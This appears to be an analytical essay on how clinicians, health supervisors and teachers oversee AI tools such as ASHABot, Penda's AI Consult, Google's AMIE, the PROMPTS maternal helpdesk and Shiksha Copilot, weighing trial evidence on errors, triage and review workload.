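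Other questions reached the ANMs with transcription errors. About 38% of all questions sent to ANMs had started as voice messages, compared with 27% of all the ASHAs' messages, so ASHABot was more likely to answer "I don't know" when an ASHA spoke her question. One transcript turned BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, into "BCC", and an ANM ignored the question because she hadn't heard of that vaccine. Another replaced the Hindi word for weight with the word for a devotional song. ANMs answered that question correctly because ASHABot had attached the recording, but they were often reluctant to play recordings in public.

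"I don't know" therefore covered two problems. Some questions had no answer in the documents, and an expert was the right person to ask. In other cases the software had misrecognized the question, and the ASHA could have fixed the problem herself by repeating it. Ramjee and colleagues recommend letting her rephrase an unclear question before it goes to an ANM. This seems the most worthwhile of their proposals because it would take no expert time. They also suggest daily limits on what each ANM contributes, and further work on paying ANMs or showing them how they compare with their peers.

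### The errors that no supervisor saw

The 264 forwarded questions were visible as gaps, but wrong answers went straight to the ASHAs without going to an ANM. In the pilot, field workers marked 9 of 299 answers (3%) inaccurate. If the same rate held among the 1,348 automatic answers in the field trial, about 40 of them were wrong. This is a rough extrapolation, because Ramjee and colleagues did not count wrong answers in the trial. They and Khushi Baby's staff monitored the conversations throughout, so they may have noticed some of the errors.

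The true number could be lower, because the team corrected the faults it found in the pilot. It could also be considerably higher, because the 3% is based on the judgement of field workers rather than doctors. The first doctor's marks imply an error rate of 6 in 63, which would mean nearly 130 wrong answers.

Only the ASHA was in a position to notice a wrong answer. At first, ASHAs tested the chatbot on things they knew and looked up its answers in their handbooks, but they checked less as their confidence in it grew. The "I don't know" replies contributed to this because ASHAs took them to mean that the chatbot answered only when it was sure. Many said they would believe the chatbot over their own ANM, partly because its welcome messages named the state health ministry as a partner. In a poll attached to a fifth of the answers, 96% of responses rated the answer helpful, but an ASHA could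 find an answer helpful without knowing it was wrong.

ASHAs reported only two occasions when an answer contradicted what they believed, and ASHABot was right both times. In one, it recommended taking iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach. The ASHA believed they should be taken at night after food, and her ANM agreed with her. If this ANM had been checking every answer, she would have rejected a correct one. Asking three ANMs would help only if the others didn't share her belief. ANMs' replies weren't always independent, either. Two who were neighbours researched questions together and answered on each other's phones.

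Experts should see some questions even when the chatbot can answer them. One ASHA, working in a crowd, gave two babies each other's vaccines. She asked ASHABot, which told her she could give the missed vaccines the following month, and she was relieved not to have to keep visiting the families. The advice may well have been right, but she had reported a medical error, and the system did not alert a supervisor because the knowledge base covered her question.

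Developers can instead send experts the questions that show signs of danger. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a WhatsApp service on which doctors and nurses advise families who have left hospital. Its software checks each message for danger signs, whether or not a model could answer it. It has sorted 152,421 questions and flagged 18.7% as emergencies. ASHABot forwarded a similar share, 16.4%, so choosing by danger need not take much more of the experts' time, although families and health workers ask different things. This method would still miss a wrong answer to a question that looks routine.

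### After the trial

ASHABot has since grown quickly, but published figures differ. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India’s frontline health workers* gives 869 ASHAs and more than 24,000 messages, when it was used only in Udaipur district. Khushi Baby's *An integrated public health platform* reports that 7,800 ASHAs asked 70,000 questions in 2025. Ho and Jain give more than 11,000 ASHAs and more than 50,000 questions, across five districts in Rajasthan and Maharashtra. The counts may cover different periods. Khushi Baby's figures work out to about nine questions per ASHA for the year, while the trial's 20 ASHAs averaged 88 messages each in three and a half months, with a field worker encouraging them.

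It is unclear whether supervisors now see more. Ho and Jain say that a pool of ANMs are "the ones who actually get every answer", which would be a large change from the design that Ramjee and colleagues published. But they are explaining that a pool replaces CataractBot's single doctor, so this may just be a loose summary. In Microsoft's account of the Udaipur expansion, nurses still answer only when the chatbot finds no clear answer, with replies "within hours". Microsoft also says that experts review the responses of its health chatbots in general, but does not specify which of ASHABot's they see. Khushi Baby's *Turning data into action for India’s public health system* promises "a human on every escalation" for its AI agents, which is again oversight of exceptions, but it does not name ASHABot.

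The workload alone doesn't rule out a change to having ANMs answer every question. Three replies to each of 70,000 questions would take nearly 1,200 ANMs answering at the trial's pace. At Salumbar's ratio of four or five ASHAs to each ANM, 7,800 ASHAs would have about 1,700 supervisors. But nobody has published a description of such a system or results from it, so it is safer to assume that ANMs still see only the questions the model cannot answer. In that case, if the pilot's error rate and the trial's share of automatic answers both held, ASHAs received nearly 1,800 wrong answers in 2025 that no supervisor checked.

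## Can a clinician keep the final decision without answering every message?

CataractBot's surgeons check every answer, while ASHABot's supervisors see only the questions the bot can't answer. Three other health projects divide the work differently. In Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, a clinician treats the patient while a model checks for mistakes. In a research system from Google, a model interviews the patient and a physician decides what to tell her. In PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, a model picks out the urgent questions for the helpdesk. The Google system and PROMPTS take over some of the clinicians' conversations. Penda's tool is meant to improve the care the clinician gives, and doesn't save her time.

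### A model that checks the clinician

Penda's 16 clinics receive more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Clinical officers treat almost every kind of illness, usually without a senior colleague to ask. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed one of them, Njeri, who had heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist. The specialist confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she says, and she credits AI Consult, the software that double-checks her work.

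Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Whenever the officer finishes a field in the patient's electronic record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o with a summary of the relevant guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. A green tick means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell, which she may open or ignore. Red is for safety-critical problems and opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing. She can then change her decision or leave it as it is.

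Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to get feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. At first the model also raised red alerts for so many gaps in the patient's history that officers couldn't realistically act on them all, so Penda made the threshold for red alerts more lenient.

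### Fewer errors, once officers heeded the alerts

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits, and 108 physicians rated the written records of 5,666 of those visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main period, which began in March, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

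These are large gains for a tool that covers every kind of visit, but many errors remained. The published figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Even when the last signal on treatment was green, they found an error in a third of visits, so a green signal is only weak evidence that the treatment was right.

The ratings are uncertain. Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 would be perfect. They also saw only the notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer ones. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care, especially for history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

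In February, before Penda began coaching, officers with the tool made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors, but neither difference was statistically significant. The software also ran silently for officers without the tool, so Penda could track the share of visits in both groups that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. At the start, this rate was 35–40% in both groups, so officers who could see the alerts resolved the problems about as often as officers who couldn't.

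Penda responded by telling each officer her rate and how it compared with her colleagues', appointing a champion in every clinic, and offering individual coaching. It also asked officers to type their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them up after the patient had left to collect medicines, too late for a warning to help. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Coaching probably explains much of this, but Penda had also fixed a fault that delayed the alerts, and the study can't separate their effects.

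The rate is a useful measure, but rewarding officers for lowering it is risky. An officer can lower it by correcting a mistake, but also by following a bad alert or rewording her notes until the colour changes. By the end of the study, the most compliant tenth of officers left no visits in red. Some red alerts are wrong, so zero is probably not the right target.

Acting on the alerts also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits where the tool ran most often. Three extra minutes per patient may lengthen the queue at a busy clinic.

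Staff reported two deaths during the study. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, for whom the software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. This happened in the first weeks, when alerts did not reliably appear, and it is unclear whether the officer saw these. The other was a young adult with chest pain whose officer did not have the tool. The software was running silently and had flagged the danger, but nobody was looking at its output.

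### No clear benefit to patients

There is little evidence that fewer errors lead to healthier patients, though they should. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were no better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' behaviour is a poor guide to the quality of their care. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after an officer had prescribed inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than when all the medicines were appropriate (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the inappropriate ones.

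*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of patient outcomes, a randomised trial in all 16 clinics. Between April and July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 2.2% of the AI Consult group and 2.0% of the control group.

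After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 585 control patients and 90 with the tool, and another contributed 24 and 329. The adjusted result was not statistically significant and is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it makes a large benefit unlikely but can't exclude a modest one.

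A panel of Kenyan family physicians did rate the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with the tool more highly. Those ratings are the basis for the title of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a news release from a research centre that took part. As in the first study, though, the improvement was in written records.

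The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Letting officers override the alerts protected patients from the few bad ones, but officers much more often used this right to set aside good advice.

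This may be one reason outcomes barely changed. The trial added no incentives or enforcement, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, which suggests officers spent little extra time on the alerts. The trial also began four days after the first study ended. If the new random assignment put some of the coached officers in the control group, what they had learned would have reduced the difference between the groups. Korom and colleagues had found signs of such learning in the first study, where the share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool.

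On current evidence, AI Consult is a cheap check that improves records and probably some decisions. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that running the model costs four US cents per patient, less than the 15 cents that officers with the tool saved on antibiotics. Their estimate excludes the cost of building the software and coaching the staff, and the coaching may matter most.

### A model that takes the history

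AI Consult needs a clinician in the room, whereas Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system, conducts the medical interview itself by text chat. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) present a "guardrailed" version that may ask questions but not give individual medical advice, which they define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. They wanted a physician to remain accountable for such advice without having to watch the conversation.

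One model asks about the patient's symptoms and history, forms a list of possible diagnoses that it doesn't reveal, and asks further questions to choose between them. A second model screens each reply and rewrites any that contains advice. If the patient asks whether she has cancer, for example, the system tells her that it can't discuss specific possibilities. When the interview ends, a third model writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.

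A physician later opens the case on a screen that shows the transcript, the note and the draft message. She can edit the note and message, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis until the physician decides.

Vedadi and colleagues tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same rule against giving advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed all the cases without knowing who had done the interview. AMIE listed the correct diagnosis first in 82% of scenarios, compared with 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53% for the early-career physicians. The comparison is a little unfair to the clinicians, who had no training in this unusual task. Doctors normally discuss a diagnosis as they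 go, and the early-career physicians were the most likely to break the rule.

The reviewing physicians approved AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Reviewing a case took them about 40% less time than physicians had spent on full text consultations in an earlier study. This saving is useful but much smaller than CataractBot's, whose doctors needed only seconds per answer. The comparison was also with typed consultations, which may be slower than talking to a patient.

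The physicians' review added less than one might hope. The independent raters scored AMIE's diagnoses as better after the physicians' edits in 4 scenarios and worse in 13. In 43% of scenarios, they also judged that the physicians had edited the patient message inappropriately or failed to make a needed edit. But the physicians also corrected invented details and added warnings about when to seek urgent care, and the ratings may not have captured the value of these changes. Physicians might do better in a real clinic, since those in the study had no special training, found the long notes tiring to review and wanted a way to question the patient directly.

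These results don't justify removing the physician. The scenarios had known answers and the patients were actors, while a real patient may leave out something important or describe it badly. All the researchers worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The study does show that requiring a doctor's signature does not by itself improve a diagnosis, even when the doctor is experienced.

### Real patients, with a physician watching

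Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues' *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), from Google and a Boston hospital, was the first study of AMIE with real patients. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. The study did not use the guardrailed design, and AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses before they saw their own clinician. A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and could stop it for reasons such as a risk of harm. Afterwards, the same physician spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

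No supervisor had to stop a chat. Three made remarks to the patient, one to rule out a possible emergency and another to clarify when to seek emergency care. This is reassuring, though zero stops in 100 chats can't exclude a true rate of stops of up to about 3%. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was correct in 56%.

Independent raters found AMIE's diagnoses about as good as those of the patients' own clinicians. The clinicians had examined the patients, but most who answered the survey had also read AMIE's list of diagnoses before the visit, so their diagnoses were not independent of it. The clinicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

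The arrangement also showed that a later check can easily fail. Clinicians were supposed to receive AMIE's transcript and summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, they said they had not had a chance to read them. Those patients arrived with a list of possible diagnoses that their clinician had not seen. Brodeur and colleagues attribute the delay partly to research staff having to email the transcripts, a step that a link to the hospital's records could remove.

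Live supervision makes sense for a first test, but it saves no physician time. Each chat occupied one physician, and the patient still needed an appointment with another clinician. These patients also weren't underserved in the way that users of CataractBot's Tamil version or ASHABot might be. They were established patients of a leading hospital, spoke English as their primary language, and needed a computer because the study did not allow phones.

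### A model that finds the urgent messages

PROMPTS uses ordinary text messages, so mothers need neither a smartphone nor an internet connection. According to MIT Solve, a platform for social projects, mothers enrol through public health facilities and receive advice timed to their stage of pregnancy or recovery. They can also write back with questions. The Agency Fund reports that the service has reached more than 2.77 million mothers and newborns.

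Jacaranda Health, which runs it, started with one person answering up to 100 questions a day. IDRC, a Canadian funder of the project, says that the daily number soon passed 1,000 and that in 2019 Jacaranda added software to sort messages by urgency and send pre-written replies. By 2024, Jacaranda had built a language model for health questions in Swahili.

Jacaranda Health's *Helpdesk Stories* describes a team that answers up to 3,000 questions a day. Most could wait, such as whether a pregnant woman may drink tea, but a message such as "I'm bleeding - what should I do?" needs an urgent reply. The software flags possible danger signs so that a helpdesk member can speak to the woman within an hour and refer her to urgent care. These women get a human reply sooner because of the model, whereas the other checks in this section either delay the answer or don't change its timing.

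It is less clear who checks replies to routine questions. According to a customer case study by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, the AI answers non-urgent questions itself and staff concentrate on urgent ones. The Rockefeller Foundation, another funder, gives much the same account. But when Jacaranda Health announced a model for five African languages, it promised to keep people involved in everything the model does, including reviewing and editing replies before mothers receive them. Both accounts could be true if the automatic replies are pre-written and staff edit only the newly generated ones. The practice may also have changed as the service grew.

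The difference matters when the software sorts a message wrongly. If staff review every generated reply, they have a second chance to notice that a headache in late pregnancy needs attention. If routine replies go out automatically, a patient whose danger sign was missed gets a calm answer, and no nurse sees her message. The key number is therefore the share of real emergencies that the software classes as routine, which can't be inferred from how quickly staff respond to flagged messages.

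Jacaranda can reduce such misses by flagging more messages, but each flagged message takes staff time. If PROMPTS flagged 18.7% of questions, like the Indian maternal triage service mentioned earlier, its helpdesk would have about 560 urgent ones on a day with 3,000 messages. That would be about 23 an hour if they arrived evenly over 24 hours, which a team could handle but one person could not.

Some evidence suggests that text messages of this kind help mothers recognise danger. In *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior*, mothers who had danger signs after giving birth in Kenyan public hospitals were 3.5 times as likely to seek care if they had received a series of texts. Those texts were scheduled, so the study supports sending the advice but not using a model to sort questions.

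### When the clinician is absent

The arrangements differ most when the responsible person is away, busy or inattentive.

| | Who sees the model's output first | Who can override it | If that person is absent or does not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult | The clinical officer | The clinical officer | Without an officer there is no visit; if she ignores an alert, her own decision stands |
| Guardrailed AMIE | The patient sees the questions; a physician sees the diagnosis and draft message | The physician | The patient gets no diagnosis or advice |
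| AMIE in Boston | The patient, while a physician watches | The watching physician during the chat; the patient's own clinician at the visit | If the clinician has not read the transcript, the patient has still seen the possible diagnoses |
| PROMPTS, urgent question | Helpdesk staff see the flagged message | Helpdesk staff | The mother waits for a person |
| PROMPTS, routine question | The mother, or staff if they review the reply | Staff, if they see it | An automatic reply still goes out; one that needs review waits |

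AI Consult does the least harm when it fails. If the officer ignores it or the connection drops, the patient gets the care she would have had without it. But it helps only people who have already reached a clinic. Guardrailed AMIE could reach patients at home, but they would have to wait whenever physicians were scarce, and that scarcity is the reason for using it. Advice to go to hospital would have to wait too, because it is individual advice, so emergencies would need an exception, such as a fixed instruction to seek urgent care that physicians approve in advance.

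PROMPTS has the opposite weakness. At night or during a strike, the software could keep answering questions about tea while a woman who is bleeding waits for a nurse. This will matter more as the service spreads. In July 2026, the Ghana Health Service and Jacaranda launched it in Accra as Nurse Mary, together with a helpdesk at a regional hospital. *GHS, Jacaranda deploy AI tool for maternal care* (Aryeetey, 2026) describes it as offering information around the clock. A model can do that alone, but speaking to a woman within an hour at any time of night requires a nurse on shift. When no nurse is free, the safest automatic reply to a danger sign tells the woman to go to the nearest hospital without waiting for a call.

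## Why give a model to teachers before students?

A teacher has time to check a lesson plan before using it, whereas a woman who is bleeding can't wait for a nurse to come on shift. Deciding what reaches pupils is also already part of a teacher's job. The best-documented attempt to build on this is Shiksha Copilot, the lesson-planning assistant that Tanuja Ganu described on the 2024 panel. Microsoft Research India developed it with the Sikshana Foundation, a non-profit that works with government schools. In Microsoft's *India's schoolteachers are drafting better lesson plans faster, thanks to a copilot*, Ganu's colleague Akshay Nambi calls the teacher the "expert in the loop" and says that students have no direct contact with the software.

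The case for starting with teachers has four premises:

1. Teachers can spot errors, because they know the subject and their pupils are still learning it.
2. Teachers know their class, so they can tell whether an accurate lesson is also a suitable one.
3. Teachers carry responsibility for what they teach, which gives them a reason to check it.
4. Pupils benefit from better lessons without having to use the model themselves.

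In *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?*, Aniefuna describes a chatbot that recommended Minecraft, a game whose world is made of blocks, for a lesson on radius and diameter. A teacher should catch this kind of error. Pupils may know Minecraft better than their teacher, but they don't yet know what a lesson on circles has to cover. Teachers also worry about giving pupils the model directly. Among teachers who said AI made them more effective, 86% were also concerned that students could become over-dependent on it, according to The New Indian Express' *72 per cent of Karnataka government school teachers positive about AI* (2026).

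### From 30 teachers to 1,043

In Shiksha Copilot's first pilots, only the teacher checked the output. Microsoft Research says the work started in just over ten schools in and around Bengaluru, while Microsoft's account covers 30 teachers in 30 schools. A teacher chose a class, subject and topic, and the software wrote a lesson plan that she could change. Ninety per cent of the teachers who responded to a survey said the plans needed minor changes at most.

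Sikshana nevertheless decided to curate the best-rated plans so that teachers could adapt an existing plan instead of generating a new one. In October 2024, Karnataka's education minister launched the tool across the state, with a first phase for 1,000 teachers (The Hindu, *Karnataka launches AI-powered digital assistant for teachers*, 2024). *Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) examines the tool's use among 1,043 teachers in 757 government schools from December 2024 to March 2025.

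By then, a team of curators reviewed each plan before teachers received it. Dennison and colleagues say this saved teachers time finding and fixing errors. That is sensible, but it qualifies the first premise, because a teacher who is able to spot an error may still have no time to look for one.

### Two layers of review

The system draws on Karnataka's textbooks for four subjects in grades 5 to 10. GPT-4o drafts the learning objectives, a list of what pupils should be able to do after the lesson, and curators revise them. The model then writes the lesson plan in English, using the revised objectives and retrieved textbook passages. The plan follows the five phases that the state's education department requires: engage, explore, explain, elaborate and evaluate. Curators rate and correct each part. A smaller model translates the plan into Kannada, and a separate group of curators corrects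 the translation.

The 23 curators, 15 for English and 8 for Kannada, were experienced teachers and student teachers, and all had a degree in the subject they reviewed. Once they had finished, any teacher in the study could make her own copy of a plan, change it and print it.

Reviewing a plan once for everyone uses expert time efficiently. Teachers made 1,480 copies of Kannada plans. If the 26 curated Kannada plans that Dennison and colleagues analysed were the only ones available, each was copied 57 times on average, including the curator's corrections and any errors the curator missed.

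Most teachers could edit plans only by hand. Sikshana gave 146 teachers, chosen for how much they used the platform, "power user" access to more AI features. They could have the model edit a plan or write a new one, and they could ask two chatbots for help, one tied to the lesson and one for general teaching advice. Sikshana opened these features in stages to collect feedback, build enthusiasm and track the cost. Those are good reasons for a staged rollout, but they have little to do with safety. The features bypass the curators, so a power user who generates a new plan is again the only person checking it. Enthusiastic users aren't necessarily careful, although the stakes were limited here because the teachers held only 193 chats in total.

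In the last month, both standard and power users also got a feature that generates question papers, and they used it to produce 211. This seems the riskiest addition. Curators had found that multiple-choice questions often contained real mistakes, such as wrong or repeated options, and they took extra care with these questions because pupils use them directly. The new question papers went to teachers without that review. Pupils who sit these tests read the model's output even though they don't use the model themselves.

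### Few edits in English, many in Kannada

| Who edited | Material | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| English curators | 7,744 content blocks | 4.1% |
| Kannada curators | Content blocks in 26 plans | 94.4% |
| Teachers, on the platform | 5,542 plans | 1.5% |

A content block is one part of a plan, such as an activity or a set of questions. English curators changed 314 blocks, and 71% of those changes affected only formatting. In the other 92 or so blocks, 1.2% of the total, they changed the content, for example by correcting a fact or clarifying an explanation. In Kannada, only 2.5% of the edited blocks had changes to formatting alone, and nearly all the rest had changes to the language.

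Some of the Kannada changes were for style or textbook convention, such as "freedom struggle" in place of "freedom fight". Others prevented confusion, as when the translation used a word for uniformity instead of symmetry in a mathematics lesson, or an unsuitable word for multiplication. Mathematics had the highest edit rate, at 99%, probably because its technical terms are rare in everyday Kannada.

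Curators edited 94.4% of the Kannada blocks, but a block counts as edited even if they changed only one word, so the share of text that was wrong may be lower. They also found the structure of the lessons largely sound. The figure comes from one small translation model from 2024–25, and a better one might need much less correction. Even so, it is a strong reason to review translations centrally, because without the curators, hundreds of teachers would each have had to correct the same words.

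But Kannada plans remained scarce. All the teachers taught in Kannada, but they used the English plan when no Kannada one existed, and made 4,064 copies of English plans. A teacher who used an English plan in a Kannada class had to translate it herself, and edit counts don't include that skilled work.

*Cornell study finds AI lesson planner saved teachers time* (2026) reports that the team is now testing the system with about 30,000 teachers in neighbouring Telangana. The main language there is Telugu, so the corrections to the Kannada plans won't carry over.

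### Where the curators' expertise mattered

The 4.1% understates what the English curators contributed, because the model wrote those plans from objectives the curators had already revised. Curators found the model's own objectives superficial. For a lesson on the reflection of light, the curators listed seven objectives. The model proposed three, which covered the laws of reflection but left out the kinds of mirror and the images they form.

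Curators said that plans written from better objectives needed little editing. One who had worked on 42 plans said, "For identifying the learning outcomes, an expert teacher is definitely required", but thought a regular teacher could find the few small problems in a finished plan. This is only the curators' impression, since nobody compared plans written from the original and the revised objectives. It is plausible, though, because omissions are harder to notice than mistakes. A teacher who reads a fluent plan about the laws of reflection may not notice that it never mentions curved mirrors.

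The finished plan for the same lesson, which Dennison and colleagues publish as a sample, contains errors that suggest curators may have checked the later stages less closely. It says that the angles of incidence and reflection lie in the same plane as the mirror's surface, but they lie in a plane at right angles to it. It also says that shaving mirrors use a magnified real image, but the image is virtual. One multiple-choice question asks which option is not a use of convex mirrors, and two of the four answers are right. A single plan can't establish an error rate, but given these mistakes, the 4.1% seems to measure how much the curators changed more than how much was wrong.

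The amount of editing also depended on the curator. Individual edit rates for the English plans ranged from 0% to 16.7%, and the variance between curators was nearly four times the variance between subjects. Some of this variation could come from differences in the plans they received, but in interviews some curators described themselves as more rigorous than others. Each plan had only one curator. Having a second curator read a small sample would show whether someone who never changes anything is getting unusually good plans or not reading them carefully enough.

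### Why teachers changed so few plans

Teachers changed 85 of their 5,542 plans on the platform, or 1.5%. The gap between this and the curators' 4.1% is larger than it seems, because the teachers' figure counts whole plans and the curators' counts blocks. English plans had about eight blocks each, so the curators' 314 edited blocks could have been in up to a third of the plans.

Trust partly explains why teachers edited so few plans. They rated about 85% of plans "very good", and their trust in educational AI was high before and after the deployment. But they also said that 13% of plans needed some improvement and 2% did not meet requirements. The share of plans they found fault with was therefore about ten times the share they edited. The gap was wider in Kannada, where they wanted improvements to 18% of plans and edited 1.3%.

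Lack of time probably accounts for much of this gap. About 61% of users were on the platform for only one day, when they generated their plans for the whole ten-week term. Most teachers used a smartphone, which is convenient for fetching a plan but awkward for rewriting one.

Teachers also made changes that the software could not record. In interviews, experienced teachers said they planned largely in their heads and combined the plans with material from training sessions, colleagues and WhatsApp groups. An English teacher with 18 years' experience said that a lesson takes 10 to 15 class periods, but the plan submitted for it fills one page. The written plan never fully described what such teachers taught, regardless of who wrote it.

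Dennison and colleagues conclude that the low edit rate doesn't mean teachers trusted the output blindly. That is fair for the 22 teachers they interviewed, but those teachers had 7 to 27 years' experience, and 10 were power users, compared with one in seven of all the teachers. Newer teachers tended to follow the written plans more closely, so teacher review is probably weakest among those least able to spot a mistake. The study relied on logs, surveys and interviews, so it can't show what teachers changed in the classroom.

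Teachers can also adapt a plan without verifying it. A teacher who replaces a treasure hunt with a relay race has fitted the lesson to her class, but she may have left in the false statement about mirrors. The unseen changes are better evidence that teachers know their class than that they catch errors.

When a teacher catches an error, only her own class benefits, because even a correction made on the platform stays in her copy and the next teacher gets the original. Dennison and colleagues suggest letting corrections spread to all users. CataractBot spreads corrections this way, but it also spread a wrong phone number and a disagreement between surgeons, so a curator should approve corrections first. A simpler start would be to use the ratings. Teachers already mark plans that need improvement, and each low rating could send the plan back to a curator without the teacher having to type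 anything.

### Knowing the class and answering for the lesson

The evidence for the second premise is good. Teachers found that material labelled "beginner" often assumed skills that their pupils lacked. One grade 6 mathematics teacher's pupils, for example, were still learning the numeracy that the beginner exercises required, which no central curator could have known. Teachers also judged what was practical. In the early pilot, Mahalakshmi Ashok ruled out a suggested blood-typing lab but thought she might bring a blood-pressure cuff from home.

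Local detail was harder to get right. Teachers liked examples from Karnataka, such as a lesson that used salty coastal air to explain rust, but an example from a distant part of the state could mean little to their pupils. Most teachers were confident that they could fill such gaps themselves. It is sensible for the model to supply more examples than anyone needs and for the teacher to pick the ones that suit the class. This works less well in very large classes, such as the classrooms of up to 70 pupils that Microsoft Research mentions, because a teacher cannot know 70 children as well as 30.

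Responsibility is less straightforward, because teachers answer for a lesson plan both when they teach from it and when they submit it to the school authorities as proof that they have prepared. The finished document carries the teacher's name, which teachers liked because it showed officials that the plan was theirs, but the name doesn't show that the teacher has read it. Some officials still insisted on handwritten plans, a rule that predates AI, because copying a plan out at least forces the teacher to engage with it. This oversight is crude and tedious, and teachers were understandably glad to escape it. Printing the plan saves time partly because the teacher no longer has to go through every line.

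If a teacher files a lesson plan but never teaches from it, an error in the plan harms no pupil. The low edit rate covers both these plans and the ones teachers used in class, so it can't show how carefully teachers read the plans they taught from.

### What reaches the pupils

Teachers reported spending 2.02 fewer hours a week on lesson planning after three months. The reduction was 2.64 hours for active users and 1.50 for less active ones. Writing a plan for the authorities had taken 45 to 90 minutes, but most teachers came to finish one in under 15. Their average score for stress from teaching demands fell by 0.72 points on a seven-point scale.

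Two hours is a large saving for an overworked teacher, but the estimate is rough. It comes from the 406 teachers who completed both surveys, and power users were overrepresented among them. The study had no comparison group, and the second survey came near the end of the school year, when teachers may have less to plan anyway. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about four hours, so some teachers probably saved nothing.

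Pupils gain only if the saved time or the better plans change the lessons. Teachers said they lectured less and used more activities, and in the survey they reported using about six activities from the plans on average. Mentors who supported the schools noticed the same shift. But other paperwork still took up class time, and some schools were badly short of staff, and a better plan does little when a class has no teacher in the room. One science and mathematics teacher said, "Only three teachers, we handle seven classes."

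Dennison and colleagues did not measure what pupils learned, so the fourth premise rests on teachers' reports that lessons improved. The model's errors can also reach pupils through those lessons, and nobody has measured these errors either.

### Centrally produced plans in Pakistan

Taleemabad, an educational technology company, supplied AI-generated lesson plans to teachers in Islamabad's public schools under NIETE, a government programme that began in 2024. EdTech Hub, a research partnership that evaluated the plans, says the programme reached 4,044 teachers and nearly 98,000 students in 341 schools. Like Shiksha Copilot, the programme gave the model's output to teachers and did not give students access to the model. But its plans were scripted and set a fixed pace, which left teachers less room to adapt them.

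Teachers thought highly of the plans. According to Taleemabad, EdTech Hub found that 65% of teachers rated the company's in-class activities as high quality, compared with 38% for the activities they had planned themselves. Yet many used the plans little or irregularly. Newer teachers valued the step-by-step guidance, while experienced ones found it restrictive. Some dropped the plans when the pace clashed with the school's exam timetable.

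EdTech Hub also describes uptake as a meaningful shift because 3,423 teachers, 85% of the total, opened at least three plans. But three plans is a low threshold for something meant for daily lessons. Shiksha Copilot's single-day users made an average of 2.6 plans, which also looks modest, but each plan could cover two or three weeks of teaching, so the counts aren't directly comparable.

The Pakistani teachers exercised the authority that an expert in the loop needs, but often by not using the lesson plan at all. This protects pupils from an unsuitable lesson but also deprives them of anything good in it. A teacher who can easily change a plan can fix the unsuitable parts and keep the rest. EdTech Hub similarly concludes that standardisation makes quality more equal but that teachers need room for their own judgement.

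There is also some evidence on pupils in Pakistan. The programme's own draft impact report (NIETE, 2026) compares results for 4,796 students in 61 schools and estimates a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 57th percentile. This is encouraging for a programme that works through teachers, but it is weak evidence about the AI plans because the programme also included teacher training and classroom coaching, and the report attributes the gain to teacher certification.

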